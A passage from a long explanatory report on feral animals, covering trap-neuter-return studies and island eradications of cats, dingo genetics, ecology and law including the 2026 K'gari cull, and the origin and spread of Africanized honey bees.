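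All three changes are likely. Sterilised cats tend to live longer, and because they have no kittens, there is more food for the kittens of females that are still fertile. Cats from surrounding streets move in. People also abandon pets, and may think it kind to leave them where somebody already feeds cats. *Four Years of Promising Trap–Neuter–Return (TNR) in Córdoba, Spain* reports that the programme achieved high sterilisation rates in 95 per cent of its colonies, but that growth in newly added colonies offset declines in the older ones.

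The work also has to continue for as long as fertile cats remain nearby. In the first example above, 30 per cent of the colony dies each year and young cats, all fertile, replace them. The team therefore has to catch three-quarters of the replacements every year, and the cats still at large are increasingly the ones that avoid traps.

### The experiment in Rishon LeZion

Most studies of TNR followed a few colonies for a short time and had no untreated cats for comparison. *Reduction of free-roaming cat population requires high-intensity neutering in spatial contiguity* (Gunther, Hawlena and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, run over 12 years in Rishon LeZion, an Israeli city of about 240,000 people near Tel Aviv. The city had no programme from 2007 to 2009. It sterilised cats intensively in about half of its neighbourhoods from late 2009 to 2014, then in all of them until the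 end of 2018. Vets operated on 22,144 cats in all.

Observers walked fixed routes, about 100 kilometres in total, in the autumns of 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2018. They counted cats and checked for ear marks. The researchers then compared the 12 areas that had the lowest share of sterilised cats in 2014 with the 15 that had the highest.

| | 12 least-treated areas | 15 most-treated areas | All 50 surveyed areas |
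|---|---|---|---|
| Share sterilised, 2014 | 19% | 80% | 51% |
| Yearly trend in cats, 2012–2014 | +21% | +4% | not given |
| Share sterilised, 2018 | 69% | 77% | 72% |
| Yearly trend in cats, 2014–2018 | −8% | −8% | about −7% |
| Cats counted, 2012 | 675 | 938 | 3,211 |
| Cats counted, 2014 | 1,000 | 1,082 | 4,062 |
| Cats counted, 2018 | 688 | 765 | 3,122 |

In the first stage, sterilising 80 per cent of the cats stopped most of the growth but did not reduce their number. The 4 per cent rise was within the margin of error. Gunther and colleagues think fertile cats were moving in from untreated streets. Once treatment covered the whole city, numbers fell everywhere. A population falling by 7 per cent a year takes almost ten years to halve.

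The remaining fertile females then raised more than twice as many kittens each. Between 2014 and 2018 the count of fertile females fell from 513 to 194, but the count of kittens fell only from 396 to 337, so the number of kittens per fertile female rose from 0.77 to 1.74. The researchers suggest that this happened because there was more food per cat and sterilised males were less aggressive. Residents' reports of dead cats had also fallen while the number of living cats was still rising, which suggests that cats were living longer.

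This is the best evidence that TNR can reduce the number of cats in an open city, but the size of the decline depends on the starting year. The 2018 count was 23 per cent below that of 2014 but only 3 per cent below that of 2012. The last stage also had no untreated areas left for comparison, so something other than TNR could have caused part of the fall. The researchers adjusted for human population and access to rubbish bins, and thought a sudden change in people's behaviour unlikely. The programme cost more than $1 million over nine years, or more than $45 a cat.

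*Effects of the Community Cats Program on Population Control* (Mitsui, Sato and Kakuma, 2020) compared an area of Tokyo with TNR to one without it over two years. Cat numbers declined at the same rate in both. Two years may have been too short to see an effect, since TNR depends on sterilised cats dying of old age and other causes.

### Successes, and comparisons with removal

*An Examination of an Iconic Trap-Neuter-Return Program* describes the best-known trap-neuter-return success, in Newburyport, Massachusetts. Volunteers began work in 1992 on a waterfront with an estimated 300 cats, and the last cat died in 2009. Besides sterilising cats, the volunteers found homes for many of the friendlier ones in the first years. The waterfront was also small enough for caretakers to watch closely.

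Other successes followed a similar pattern. *The Role of Veterinarians in Managing Community Cats* cites a review of 66 programmes, in which those that combined TNR with removal for at least nine years reduced cat numbers by 54 to 100 per cent. Removal meant adoption, or putting down cats that were severely ill. Because every adopted cat leaves the colony at once, it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from sterilisation.

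In models, removal generally reduces cat numbers more than TNR does. *Cats Are Not Fish* describes a model in which a population declined only if people sterilised more than 75 per cent of the fertile cats each year, or removed at least 50 per cent of all the cats. Faunalytics' *Modeling Free-Roaming Cat Management Strategies* reports modelling in which TNR reduced numbers by a quarter to a half, and removal reduced them much further.

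Supporters of TNR cite a different result from another model, described in "A Long-Term Lens". The ASPCA, which helped pay for the research, reports in *New Study* that intensive TNR led to 31 times fewer preventable cat deaths over ten years than doing nothing, largely because fewer kittens were born to die young. Best Friends, which also promotes TNR, acknowledges in *Even wildlife conservationists agree* that in this model people had to sterilise 75 per cent of the target cats every six months to reduce numbers as much as even modest removal did.

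Real TNR programmes may do worse than models predict. Gunther and colleagues point out that earlier models ignored the fact that the remaining cats survive better, and assumed that immigration didn't depend on how crowded an area was. Culling has the same problems, and several culls have failed to reduce cat numbers. A city that kills a few cats whenever somebody complains may therefore achieve no more than a TNR programme that sterilises only a few.

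### What the two sides value

Supporters of TNR care mainly about the welfare of individual cats. They believe that a healthy stray's life is worth protecting, and that people owe it care because people put it there. *Implementing Nonlethal Solutions for Free-Roaming Cat Management in a County*, an account of programmes in Florida, quotes an earlier author: "we caused the problem and we should be responsible for a solution". Supporters also argue that residents will help catch cats to be sterilised but not to be killed, which matters because a programme needs access to nearly every yard. Sterilising also reduces fighting, noise and the number of sick kittens, even if the number of adults barely changes.

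Conservation biologists also argue from human responsibility, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They say that because people introduced cats, people should protect the native animals that cats eat. Loss and colleagues object that officials base cat policy on animal welfare and ignore the ecological effects. Waiting ten years for a colony to halve may be too long for a rare species. Defenders of such species think the people who want to keep cats outdoors should have to show that the cats are harmless.

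Wild prey can suffer too, so the dispute is not simply one of individual animals against species. One unowned hunting cat kills about 35 birds and 234 mammals a year at the middle rates that Loss and colleagues used. Anyone who objects, for the cat's sake, to killing it has to explain why those deaths count for less. Some supporters of trap-neuter-return answer that many of the victims are rats and mice that people would poison anyway. That is often true in city centres, but 75 to 100 per cent of the mammals were native in the suburban and rural studies that Loss and colleagues reviewed.

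Feeding the cats might reduce the conflict. *Evaluating the Effects of Managed Free-Roaming Cat Populations on Prey* inferred the diets of 122 cats on a rural property in British Columbia from chemical markers in their fur. After TNR and regular feeding began, the cats ate mostly commercial food and little wild prey. But a nearby mink farm, whose raw feed the cats had been eating, closed at about the same time. The markers also show only what a cat eats, and a well-fed cat may kill a bird without eating it. The case for TNR is strongest in dense cities with few vulnerable species, and very weak beside a nesting colony of rare birds.

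### Clearing cats from islands

Conservation agencies aim to remove every cat from islands where no cat owners live. New Zealand has cleared cats from Raoul, Rangitoto and other islands. Cats are harder to find than goats, and Judas animals are of little use because cats hunt alone.

One of the longest campaigns against feral cats was on Marion Island, a South African possession of about 290 square kilometres in the southern Indian Ocean. Staff at its weather station brought in five cats in 1949 to control mice. By 1977 there were about 3,400, and they were killing hundreds of thousands of burrowing seabirds a year. Scientists then released cats infected with feline panleukopenia, a viral disease to which the island's cats had no immunity. The disease killed about four-fifths of them within five years, but the survivors became resistant and the decline slowed.

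From 1986, teams hunted the remaining cats at night with spotlights and shotguns, and later also used traps and poisoned chicks as bait. They caught the last cats in 1991, 14 years after the release of the virus. As with goats, the method that killed most of the animals could not kill them all. The mice remained and later began attacking albatross chicks.

### Policy in Australia and New Zealand

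Australia has no means of removing cats from the whole continent, so it aims to protect vulnerable species from them. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Threat abatement plan for predation by feral cats 2024* (2024) is a joint plan of the federal government and every state and mainland territory except Queensland. For the most vulnerable species, it calls for more cat-free islands and fenced reserves. Where native animals can survive a few cats, land managers are to keep cat numbers low around the animals' important populations. The plan also seeks better habitat over large areas and fewer roaming cats near towns. State governments and landholders do most of the work, and the federal government had committed more than $60 million to 55 projects by September 2024.

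Rules for pet cats are also tightening. Western Australia passed a new Cat Act in November 2026 that lets local councils require owners to keep cats contained. More than two-thirds of the state's councils had already signalled they would consider such rules, according to Cedar News' *WA councils given the green light to put roaming cats on lockdown* (2026). Cr Sky (2026), a local councillor who supports the change, argues that containment is also safer for the cats, but acknowledges vocal opposition.

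New Zealand has made feral cats a target of Predator Free 2050, its programme to eradicate selected predators from the whole country. 1News' *'Stone cold killer' feral cats added to Predator Free 2050 strategy* (2025) reports that the government announced the change in November 2025, and that it was the first to the target list since 2016. More than 90 per cent of 3,398 public submissions had called for adding feral cats or managing cats better. The change took effect in the Department of Conservation's strategy, *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand*, published in March 2026.

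Until 2030 the programme will mainly develop methods and test them in selected areas, so the listing doesn't mean that nationwide eradication has begun. Nobody knows how many feral cats there are, though estimates start at 2.4 million. Staff now use traps, guns and poison, and are testing a meat bait for large areas. In July 2026 the government gave $3.9 million for work near Dunedin that will remove feral cats, stoats and possums, according to New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026). Private trappers still lacked a suitable permit. Otago Daily Times' *Permit system for feral cat trapping to be rolled out* (2026) describes a hunter who spent weeks adapting a form meant for possum fur, and reports that an online permit was due within a year.

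Catching a single cat can take a great deal of effort. Ynet's *The End of "Nine Lives"* (2026) reports that trappers in New Zealand spent almost three years pursuing a cat that had killed dozens of rare ducks before they caught and shot it. Some people were pleased, and others objected to how it died.

The Department of Conservation promises never to target pets or strays. About 40 per cent of New Zealand households have a cat, so the programme would probably lose public support without that promise. But strays can have feral young, and owners can abandon more cats. According to the strategy, eliminating feral cats will require national rules on cat ownership, which New Zealand does not yet have.

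## The dingo: an ancient dog that became a top predator

The dingo is a free-living dog whose ancestors crossed to Australia by boat more than 3,000 years ago and spread over the whole mainland. It is now the largest land predator there and can kill a kangaroo. No known animal has been feral for longer, except possibly Przewalski's horse, whose domestic past is disputed. Many Australians regard the dingo as native, and governments protect it in some places and poison it in others.

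### When dogs reached Australia

The oldest securely dated dingo bones are 3,081 to 3,348 years old, according to *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication*. Australia had no members of the dog family before dingoes arrived, though people had already lived there for at least 50,000 years. Dingoes apparently never reached Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the mainland about 11,000 years ago, so they probably arrived on the mainland after that. Archaeologists think seafaring hunter-gatherers brought them, but nobody has identified these people.

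DNA suggests that dingoes reached Australia earlier. In *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) sequenced ten dingoes and two New Guinea singing dogs, which are closely related free-living dogs from the New Guinea highlands. They compared these with 97 published genomes, nearly all from other dogs and wolves. After the singing dogs, the dingo's closest relatives were village dogs in Indonesia, followed by dogs from southern China. They estimate that the dingo and Indonesian lines split about 8,300 years ago (range 5,400 to 11,200), and they take this as the date dingoes arrived in Australia.

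But a split date only shows when two populations stopped interbreeding, which could have happened on an Asian island thousands of years before anyone took a dog to Australia. Dingoes may have arrived somewhat earlier than the oldest known bones, since archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first dingoes. But if dingoes arrived 8,300 years ago, there are no securely dated bones from their first 5,000 years on the continent. It seems more likely that they arrived not long before 3,300 years ago.

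The date also affects who could have brought dingoes to Australia. Zhang and colleagues reject an Indian origin for the good reason that Indian dogs belong to a different branch of the family tree. They also reject the Austronesian peoples, who spread through the islands of South-East Asia, because they reached New Guinea only about 3,600 years ago, too late to have brought dingoes. That argument fails if the date from the bones is right.

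Ancient DNA has been more useful for studying what happened after the dogs landed. Souilmi, Wasef and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient genomes reveal over two thousand years of dingo population structure*, tested 42 old specimens and got usable nuclear DNA from nine. These were between 400 and 2,746 years old, so all nine animals lived before British colonists brought their own dogs in 1788. They already showed the division between today's two main dingo groups, one in the south-east and one across the rest of the mainland, so colonial persecution and modern fences can't have created it. Ancient dingoes from the New South Wales coast also shared more gene variants with singing dogs than those from southern Australia did. Two separate landings would explain this, though Souilmi and colleagues say other histories would also fit.

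### Whether the dingo's ancestors were domesticated

Ballard and Wilson leave open whether people had domesticated the dingo's ancestors or merely tamed them, in which case the dingo would not count as feral. They propose a genetic test to distinguish the two. If people had only tamed the ancestors, later natural selection should mainly have affected genes involved in tolerating people. If people had also bred them deliberately, natural selection should also have affected the genes that breeders had changed. The test is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly which genes belong in each set.

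The dingo probably descends from domestic dogs, since its nearest relatives are village dogs. In *The Australian dingo is an early offshoot of modern breed dogs* (2022), Matt Field and colleagues compared the genome of a desert dingo with those of five breeds and a Greenland wolf, and found that the dingo line branched off before the five breeds separated from one another. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' tree, in which dingoes and East Asian dogs form one branch and most other dogs form another. The early split doesn't mean that the dingo is older than every other living kind of dog.

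People in Australia seem to have had little control over the dingo's breeding. Aboriginal people took pups from wild dens and raised them as companions, and most of the animals returned to the bush to breed once they matured. If domestication requires controlled breeding, camp dingoes were tame rather than domesticated, much like Asian work elephants.

### What changed in the genome

Zhang and colleagues looked for genes that natural selection had changed since the dogs went wild. They divided the genome into segments of 20,000 DNA letters and measured how much the dingo differed from two other groups of dogs in each one. If T is a measure of the genetic difference between two groups, the change that took place on the dingo's own branch is

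(T between dingo and group A + T between dingo and group B − T between A and B) / 2.

If the dingo differs from each group by 0.5 and the two groups differ from each other by 0.2, the change on the dingo's branch is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. Zhang and colleagues took the 5 per cent of segments with the highest values and kept those that also contained unusually long stretches of identical DNA, a sign that a variant has spread quickly. This left 87 segments containing 50 genes. Genes for digestion and metabolism were more common among them than expected by chance, which fits a change in diet from human scraps to hunted meat. Other genes in the set affect reproduction and the nervous system.

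Thirteen of the 50 genes were closer to the wolf's version than to the version in dogs from southern East Asia. One of them, ARHGEF7, helps nerve cells form connections. Every dingo in the sample had the same variant of this gene, as did 93 per cent of the wolves but only a third of the East Asian dogs. In laboratory cells, this variant reduced the activity of a DNA switch that controls the gene. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variant affects behaviour, but nobody has shown this in a living dingo.

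Chance could also account for some of these differences. *Genomic signatures of bottleneck and founder effects in dingoes* reports that dingoes have 36 per cent less genetic diversity than highly inbred dog breeds, and more harmful mutations, probably because a few animals founded the population. In a small population, a variant can spread to every animal without being useful. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations of the dingo's population history to allow for this and got consistent results, but with so few animals, the 50 genes are best treated as candidates.

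The dingo also has few copies of AMY2B, the gene for an enzyme that digests starch. *Genome Sequencing Highlights the Dynamic Early History of Dogs* found two copies in the dingo, the same number as in wolves, compared with three or four in the Siberian husky and 29 in the saluki, a breed from the Middle East. *Diet adaptation in dog reflects spread of prehistoric agriculture* found a median of 11 copies in dogs from regions with early farming and three in dogs from elsewhere. The dingo's ancestors most likely left before farming had changed the dogs around them. In that case, the dingo inherited its low copy number rather than evolving it in the wild. But singing dogs have extra copies, so either they gained them separately or dingoes lost theirs.

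### The hybrid dispute

For years most researchers believed that dingoes were disappearing through interbreeding with pets and farm dogs. Their standard test compared about two dozen short, repetitive stretches of DNA. By one estimate that Souilmi and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 per cent of wild dogs in the south-east were pure dingoes. Later work raised this to between 18 and 41 per cent. Stephens, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *An isolated population reveals greater genetic structuring of the Australian dingo*, still classed only about 30 per cent of their southern Australian sample as likely pure, and classed every animal they tested from an isolated population in western Victoria as a hybrid.

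Weeks, Kriesner and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic structure and common ancestry expose the dingo-dog hybrid myth*, came to the opposite conclusion, finding no evidence that genes from modern dogs had entered the wild population. They used thousands of genetic markers from 380 free-ranging animals, most from the south-east, along with 39 domestic dogs and 15 captive hybrids of known parentage. The team included Kylie Cairns, who had led the work behind the estimate of 18 to 41 per cent.

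Weeks and colleagues think that the older studies misclassified shared ancestry as recent interbreeding. Dingoes and dogs have a common ancestor, so they would share some genetic variants even if they had not interbred since. The computer program that most researchers used can't distinguish between the two causes, and inbreeding can also distort its results. The western Victorian dingoes are especially inbred, which may be why the older test classed all of them as hybrids. *Elucidating biogeographical patterns in Australian native canids using genome wide SNPs* also reports at least three distinct dingo lineages. A test that uses one lineage as the standard for a pure dingo could easily misclassify the others as part dog.

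To separate the two causes, Weeks and colleagues used the singing dog for comparison. They looked at places in the genome where domestic dogs have a newer variant that wolves lack, and where either the dingo or the singing dog has it too, but not both. If only chance inheritance from a common ancestor is at work, dogs should match each of them equally often. Interbreeding in Australia would add matches with the dingo. If S is the number of matches with the singing dog and G the number with the dingo, the test statistic is

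D = (S − G) / (S + G).

If the singing dog and the dingo have 100 matches each, D is zero. If the singing dog has 100 and the dingo has 150, D is −0.2, which would point to interbreeding.

The test would miss dog ancestry in the dingoes if the singing dogs had it too, and an average over many animals can miss a few hybrids. Zhang and colleagues found signs of European dog ancestry in three of their dingoes. Souilmi and colleagues found little recent dog ancestry in modern dingoes when they used their ancient genomes as a standard, but the older test had already classed those dingoes as pure. Dingoes can mate with dogs, as the captive hybrids show. It now looks unlikely that most wild dingoes are hybrids, but "no evidence of interbreeding" is probably too strong a claim to make about every region.

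The Wangaratta Chronicle's *Dingo 'threatened' tag contested* reports that the Victorian Farmers Federation regards new genetic research as proof of hybridisation and says dingoes shouldn't be protected.

### Thylacines, devils and the dingo fence

Two large marsupial predators, the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil, once lived on the mainland. Both disappeared from it about 3,200 years ago, according to *High-quality fossil dates support a synchronous, Late-Holocene extinction of devils and thylacines in mainland Australia* (White, Saltré and colleagues, 2018). The oldest dingo bones are close to that age, and both species survived in Tasmania, which had no dingoes. Dingoes could have competed with them for prey or killed them.

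But the mainland differed from Tasmania in other ways too. Its human population was growing, people were adopting new hunting tools, and the climate was becoming less predictable. Prowse and colleagues (2014) modelled these pressures together in *An ecological regime shift resulting from disrupted predator–prey interactions in Holocene Australia*, and found that human hunting and competition were the most probable cause of the mainland extinctions. The argument that dingoes were responsible also depends on when they arrived. If they had been there for 8,300 years, the three predators would have lived side by side for five millennia. The later arrival date is consistent with dingoes causing the extinctions, but the timing is also consistent with the human explanation.

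The dingo's present effects are easier to study because the 5,614-kilometre dingo fence keeps dingoes out of the sheep country of the south-east. In *Does dingo predation control the densities of kangaroos and emus?*, Caughley and colleagues (1980) counted animals from the air near the point where New South Wales, Queensland and South Australia meet. Red kangaroos and emus were far more numerous on the New South Wales side, where graziers had removed the dingoes. In *Keystone effects of an alien top-predator stem extinctions of native mammals*, Letnic, Koch and colleagues (2009) compared sites with and without dingoes across the arid zone. They found more signs of kangaroos and foxes, less grass and fewer small native mammals where dingoes were scarce. They argue that dingoes protect small mammals by suppressing foxes, which eat them, and kangaroos, which eat the grass that hides them.

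Benjamin Allen and colleagues argue in *As clear as mud* (2013) that the two sides of the fence differ in more than dingoes. Graziers mostly run sheep inside the fence and cattle outside it. Soils, watering points and the shooting of kangaroos also vary, and graziers may have put the fence where the land changed. Many surveys counted tracks, which can reflect how active animals are as well as how many there are. Allen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they poisoned dingoes in some areas but not others, and they saw no consistent rise in foxes or cats.

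Letnic and his colleagues reply that the pattern holds when they compare similar dunes close to the fence, and also appears far from the fence wherever people kill dingoes intensively. They also point out that the poisoning in Allen's experiments often failed to keep dingo numbers down for long, and where it failed, the experiments can't show what happens without dingoes. In a more direct trial, Katherine Moseby and colleagues (2012) put dingoes in a large fenced paddock with foxes and cats. The foxes soon died, although in the open they could have run away.

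The evidence is strongest for kangaroos, because the contrast is large and dingo predation is an obvious cause. An effect on foxes is plausible in the desert. The benefit to small mammals is less certain, because dingoes must suppress foxes enough and eat fewer small mammals than those foxes would have. Results from desert dunes may not apply to the forests of the south-east.

### Native, feral or wild in law

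Australia's federal environment law counts a species as native if it was present before 1400, so dingoes qualify but cats and horses do not. The case for considering dingoes native rests on how long they have lived in Australia and on their relationship with the animals they hunt, unlike the case made for American horses.

People can kill dingoes even though they count as native, because the states make most of the rules. South Australia requires landholders inside the fence to control dingoes, but tolerates them as wildlife outside it. Queensland protects them in national parks and treats them as pests elsewhere. New South Wales includes them among the "wild dogs" that land managers must control. Victoria lists the dingo as threatened, but a 2024 order lets people kill dingoes until 2028 on private land in the east of the state and in a strip of public land beside it. The state has restored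 full protection in the north-west. *High-tech approach to livestock, dingo protection* (Wimmera Mallee News, 2026) reports a trial there of drones to protect livestock while conserving dingoes.

The dispute over hybrids matters because, as Weeks and colleagues point out, officials in the south-east have protected "pure" dingoes while allowing people to kill hybrids. If most of the animals are hybrids, poison baits kill mainly dogs of mixed descent, but if Weeks and colleagues are right, the baits kill a threatened native animal that has been mislabelled. Purity is a poor guide to behaviour, though, since a dingo with one domestic great-grandparent can still hunt kangaroos and a pure one can still kill sheep.

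Graziers want wild dogs controlled wherever the animals breed. According to Burton (2026), in *Wild dog control needed in national parks to protect livestock*, the state's farming association, NSW Farmers, argues that the case for control in parks is the same for farmers and environmentalists, because wild dogs kill native animals as well as livestock. Many conservation biologists would answer that foxes and cats do more harm and may benefit when dingoes are killed. *Genomic signatures of bottleneck and founder effects in dingoes* urges managers to consider the dingo's low genetic diversity before they use lethal control.

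The dingo appears in the stories and spiritual beliefs of many Aboriginal people, and some communities once buried dingoes the way they buried people. Aboriginal objections to dingo control therefore concern who has authority over the animals as well as how many survive.

### The K'gari killings of 2026

These views came into conflict in January 2026 on K'gari, formerly Fraser Island, off the Queensland coast. On 19 January, people found the body of Piper James, a 19-year-old Canadian backpacker, on a beach with dingoes nearby. A coroner found that dingoes had bitten her while she was alive, but that she had most likely drowned (Smith, 2026, *Will killing dingoes on K’gari make visitors safer?*).

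Six days after her death, the state's environment minister, Andrew Powell, announced that rangers would kill every dingo involved. *Statement from the Minister for the Environment and Tourism* (Powell, 2026) cites aggressive behaviour that rangers had seen in the pack that week and calls the animals an unacceptable risk to the public. The pack had ten members. Rangers had killed eight dingoes by mid-February (Prestipino, 2026, *K'gari management overhaul urged after fatal attack*).

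The government argued that a pack that had bitten someone and was still behaving aggressively could bite again. Smith, a psychologist who studies dingoes, doubts that killing the pack made visitors safer. Mathew Crowther, a biologist who worked on the fence study with Letnic, called the decision "unwise" and said officials had consulted neither dingo experts nor the Butchulla people, the island's traditional owners (Mew, *Science Deadline*). Other wildlife experts said in Arab News' *Backlash as Australia kills dingoes after backpacker death* (2026) that the killings could threaten the island's dingo population. That population is small and cut off from the mainland, so losing a pack matters more there than it would elsewhere.

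It is also unclear who made the decision. Powell's statement attributes it to the environment department, but a Butchulla representative said in Noosa Today's *‘Shock and grief’ at dingo cull* (2026) that the department had described it as a ministerial direction. The Butchulla, who call the dingo *wongari*, learned of the decision on the afternoon of the public announcement. Their corporation has since called for a new management plan, led by traditional owners, that draws on seasonal knowledge of the animals and provides for action before an attack occurs.

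## Africanized honey bees: a breeding programme that escaped

Africanized honey bees descend from African queens that the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr imported in 1956 and from European honey bees that already lived in the Americas. Kerr wanted a gentle bee that would make plenty of honey in the tropics. Swarms escaped from his apiary in 1957, and their descendants reached Texas in 1990. Newspapers called them "killer bees" because they sting in far greater numbers than European bees, but Brazilian beekeepers now generally prefer them.

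The bees are exoferal because they come from a cross between subspecies. Whether they are fully feral is debatable, since most of their ancestry comes from the African subspecies *Apis mellifera scutellata*, which beekeepers had bred much less than European bees. The Americas had no native honey bees, so the newcomers had no wild population to interbreed with.

### What the programme was for

European honey bees did poorly in Brazil. In the 1950s the country produced only about 5,000 tonnes of honey a year, and diseases had killed many colonies since the 1940s. *Aspectos históricos da abelha africanizada e seus impactos na apicultura brasileira* (Drumond, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that beekeepers pressed the agriculture ministry for better stock. African bees had a reputation for large honey crops. Time's *Danger from the African Queens* reported that they made 30 per cent more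 honey and worked in weather that slowed other bees.

Kerr travelled through southern and eastern Africa in late 1956, partly with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. By his own later account, he collected 133 queens. Of these, 47 survived, 46 from around Pretoria in South Africa and one from Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania). He discarded 12 and quarantined the other 35 in a eucalyptus forest near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo. However, *Warwick Kerr Answers*, a 1993 interview, gives 63 live queens, and *Time* gives 20.

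Kerr knew that the bees were aggressive. In 1957 he wrote that this was their only serious defect, and that crossing them with gentle Italian bees should remove it by the third or fourth generation, but the bees escaped before he could finish the crossing.

### Two accounts of the escape

A honey bee colony usually has one egg-laying queen, thousands of female workers and, in season, some male drones. When it swarms, the queen leaves with part of the colony to found a new nest. Kerr's team had fitted the hives with queen excluders, screens with gaps wide enough for a worker but too narrow for a queen.

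In Kerr's account, a visitor noticed that the bees were losing a lot of pollen, took the queen excluders off 35 hives and told nobody for ten days. By then, 26 colonies had left. IFLScience's *Killer Bees Were Created By Scientists In An Experiment That Went Wrong* quotes the entomologist Eric Mussen, who calls this the best-known and most sensationalised version. In Mussen's telling, the visitor disliked seeing queens confined, and about 20 colonies escaped. Michener also gives 26 in *Social Insects in the Tropics*, and cites a 1974 letter in which Kerr reported that the queen from Tanganyika was among those that escaped.

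Moore, Wilson and Skinner (2015), in *Africanized Bees*, dispute that the release was purely accidental, citing Kerr's 1967 paper, in which he describes rearing African queens, inseminating them with sperm from Italian drones and giving them to beekeepers in southern Brazil. In 1994 Kerr acknowledged handing out 20 such queens between 1957 and 1960. He said that 15 had died naturally and beekeepers had killed the other five. Drumond and colleagues found no record of any more.

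Both accounts can be true. The deaths of the 20 queens don't show that their lines died out, because a queen can leave daughters and drones behind. Schneider, DeGrandi-Hoffman and Smith (2004) hold in *The African Honey Bee* that people who distributed queens helped to establish the first population. Nobody can now say how much the escape and the gifts each contributed. But if the gifts mattered, better screens would not have been enough to contain the bees, because the programme was sending out African stock before anyone had bred a reliably gentle line.

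### From Rio Claro to Texas

The bees probably spread mostly on their own at first, because Brazilian beekeepers were destroying the swarms they found and had little reason to move them. Once the beekeepers had accepted the bees, they carried hives to new areas.

Studies reviewed by Schneider and colleagues imply that the bees reached Venezuela in about 1977, Costa Rica in 1983 and Honduras in 1985. *Africanization of a feral honey bee (Apis mellifera) population in South Texas* dates their arrival in Mexico to 1986. They crossed into Texas in 1990 and reached New Mexico and Arizona within two years.

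Estimates of the bees' speed through the tropics range from 160 to 500 kilometres a year. Rio Claro is roughly 7,600 kilometres in a straight line from the southern tip of Texas, which gives an average of 230 kilometres a year over 33 years. The bees took a longer route through Panama, so their actual average was higher. For comparison, feral pigs in the United States advanced north at less than 13 kilometres a year even after their spread had sped up.

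### How African ancestry prevailed

Swarms led by the female-line descendants of African queens moved across the continent and founded their own colonies. Bees inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, and more than 97 per cent of the feral colonies tested in Brazil, Venezuela, Honduras and Mexico had African mitochondrial DNA. Researchers had at first expected the African bees to blend into the European population as African drones mated with European queens and African traits weakened over time.

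Fast growth helped the African bees. Their colonies collect more pollen than European ones and use two to four times as much comb for rearing young, so they are ready to swarm sooner. In the American tropics, one colony can become 16 in a year, while feral European colonies in temperate regions increase three- to sixfold at most. At those rates, one African colony could become 256 in two years, and one European colony no more than 36. This somewhat overstates the African bees' advantage, because the European figures come from places with a winter.

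African bees are also quicker to abscond, which means the whole colony abandons its nest and looks for another. Beekeepers dislike this, but it lets a wild colony escape predators or a local shortage of flowers. The bees also accept a wide range of nest sites. Drumond and colleagues report nests in cavities from under 10 litres to 120 litres.

African ancestry became predominant even where European bees were abundant, so numbers alone can't explain the outcome. Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula had one of the world's densest concentrations of European hives. Before the African bees arrived, about 90 per cent of the bees there had eastern European mitochondrial DNA. By 1998, 61 per cent of managed colonies and 87 per cent of feral ones had African mitochondrial DNA.

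Mating explains much of the change in managed hives. A young queen mates in flight with up to 17 or so drones from the surrounding area, and a beekeeper has little control over which ones. African colonies produce proportionately more drones. Some of these drones also move into European hives, where the workers feed them and may raise fewer drones of their own. If a share m of the drones that a queen mates with are African and the rest are European, the expected European share of her daughters' ancestry is

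(her own European share + 1 − m) / 2.

Suppose m is 0.9 and a beekeeper starts with a purely European queen. Her daughters are 55 per cent European, her granddaughters 32.5 per cent and her great-granddaughters about 21 per cent. A hive that raises its own queens can lose most of its European ancestry in three replacements, even if no African swarm comes near it. It is less clear whether African drones are more successful than European ones when the two are equally common. Drumond and colleagues cite Brazilian experiments in which Africanized drones were almost twice as successful, but Schneider and colleagues considered only the advantage in numbers firmly established.

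African ancestry may gain another advantage when a colony replaces its queen. The workers raise several young queens, and the first to emerge tries to kill the rest. Queens with African fathers develop faster, by about a day in some comparisons, and kill more rivals. However, most experiments used colonies with only two groups of fathers, which are much simpler than normal hives.

African bees can also take over a European hive directly. A small swarm enters, the resident queen dies, and the African queen starts laying in her place. Researchers have recorded this in 5 per cent of European colonies a year in Venezuela, 10 to 25 per cent in southern Arizona, and 0 to 40 per cent in different parts of Mexico. Colonies without a queen are especially vulnerable, though nobody yet understands how the swarms find them.

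Some researchers think hybrids are also weaker, particularly those with European mothers, which would remove European ancestry even faster. The evidence is mixed, and some European genes have persisted for decades. In the United States, the varroa mite also helped the bees. This parasite, which African bees resist better, killed many feral European colonies in the 1990s and left their nest sites empty.

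### Where the spread stopped

African bees evolved where the main hardship is a lack of rain and flowers. They build small nests and store little honey, so many colonies die in a long winter. Forecasts of how far north they would spread in the United States nevertheless ranged from central California to the Canadian border.

In *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry*, Calfee, Agra and colleagues (2020) tested whether climate had stopped the spread of Africanized bees. They analysed the genomes of 313 foraging bees caught along two north–south lines, 646 kilometres long in California and 878 kilometres long in Argentina. In Argentina the African share of ancestry fell from 77 per cent in the north to less than 5 per cent in the south. In California it fell from 42 per cent in the south to about zero at Davis, near Sacramento.

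They described the change with an S-shaped curve. If x is the distance from the equator in degrees of latitude, the expected African share is

A = M / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))).

M is the maximum share, set at 84 per cent, the figure for Brazil. The parameter c is the latitude at which the share drops to half of that maximum, and b is a negative number that determines how steeply it drops. The best fit for c was 32.7 degrees north in California and 32.3 degrees south in Argentina.

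The close match is good evidence for a climatic limit. The northern bees had travelled more than five times as far as the southern ones to get that far from the equator. If only time had limited their spread, the southern bees should have been much closer to the pole. But Calfee and colleagues could not identify which part of the climate matters, because latitude predicted ancestry better than any temperature or rainfall measure they tried.

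The limit is also gradual. In South America, ancestry at a typical stretch of DNA shifts from African to European over about 960 kilometres, and the steepest shift takes 555 kilometres. This suggests that many genes each have a small effect on how well a bee copes with cold. A few African stretches have spread hundreds of kilometres beyond the rest, probably because they also help bees in cool places. A warmer climate could move the whole gradient towards the poles.

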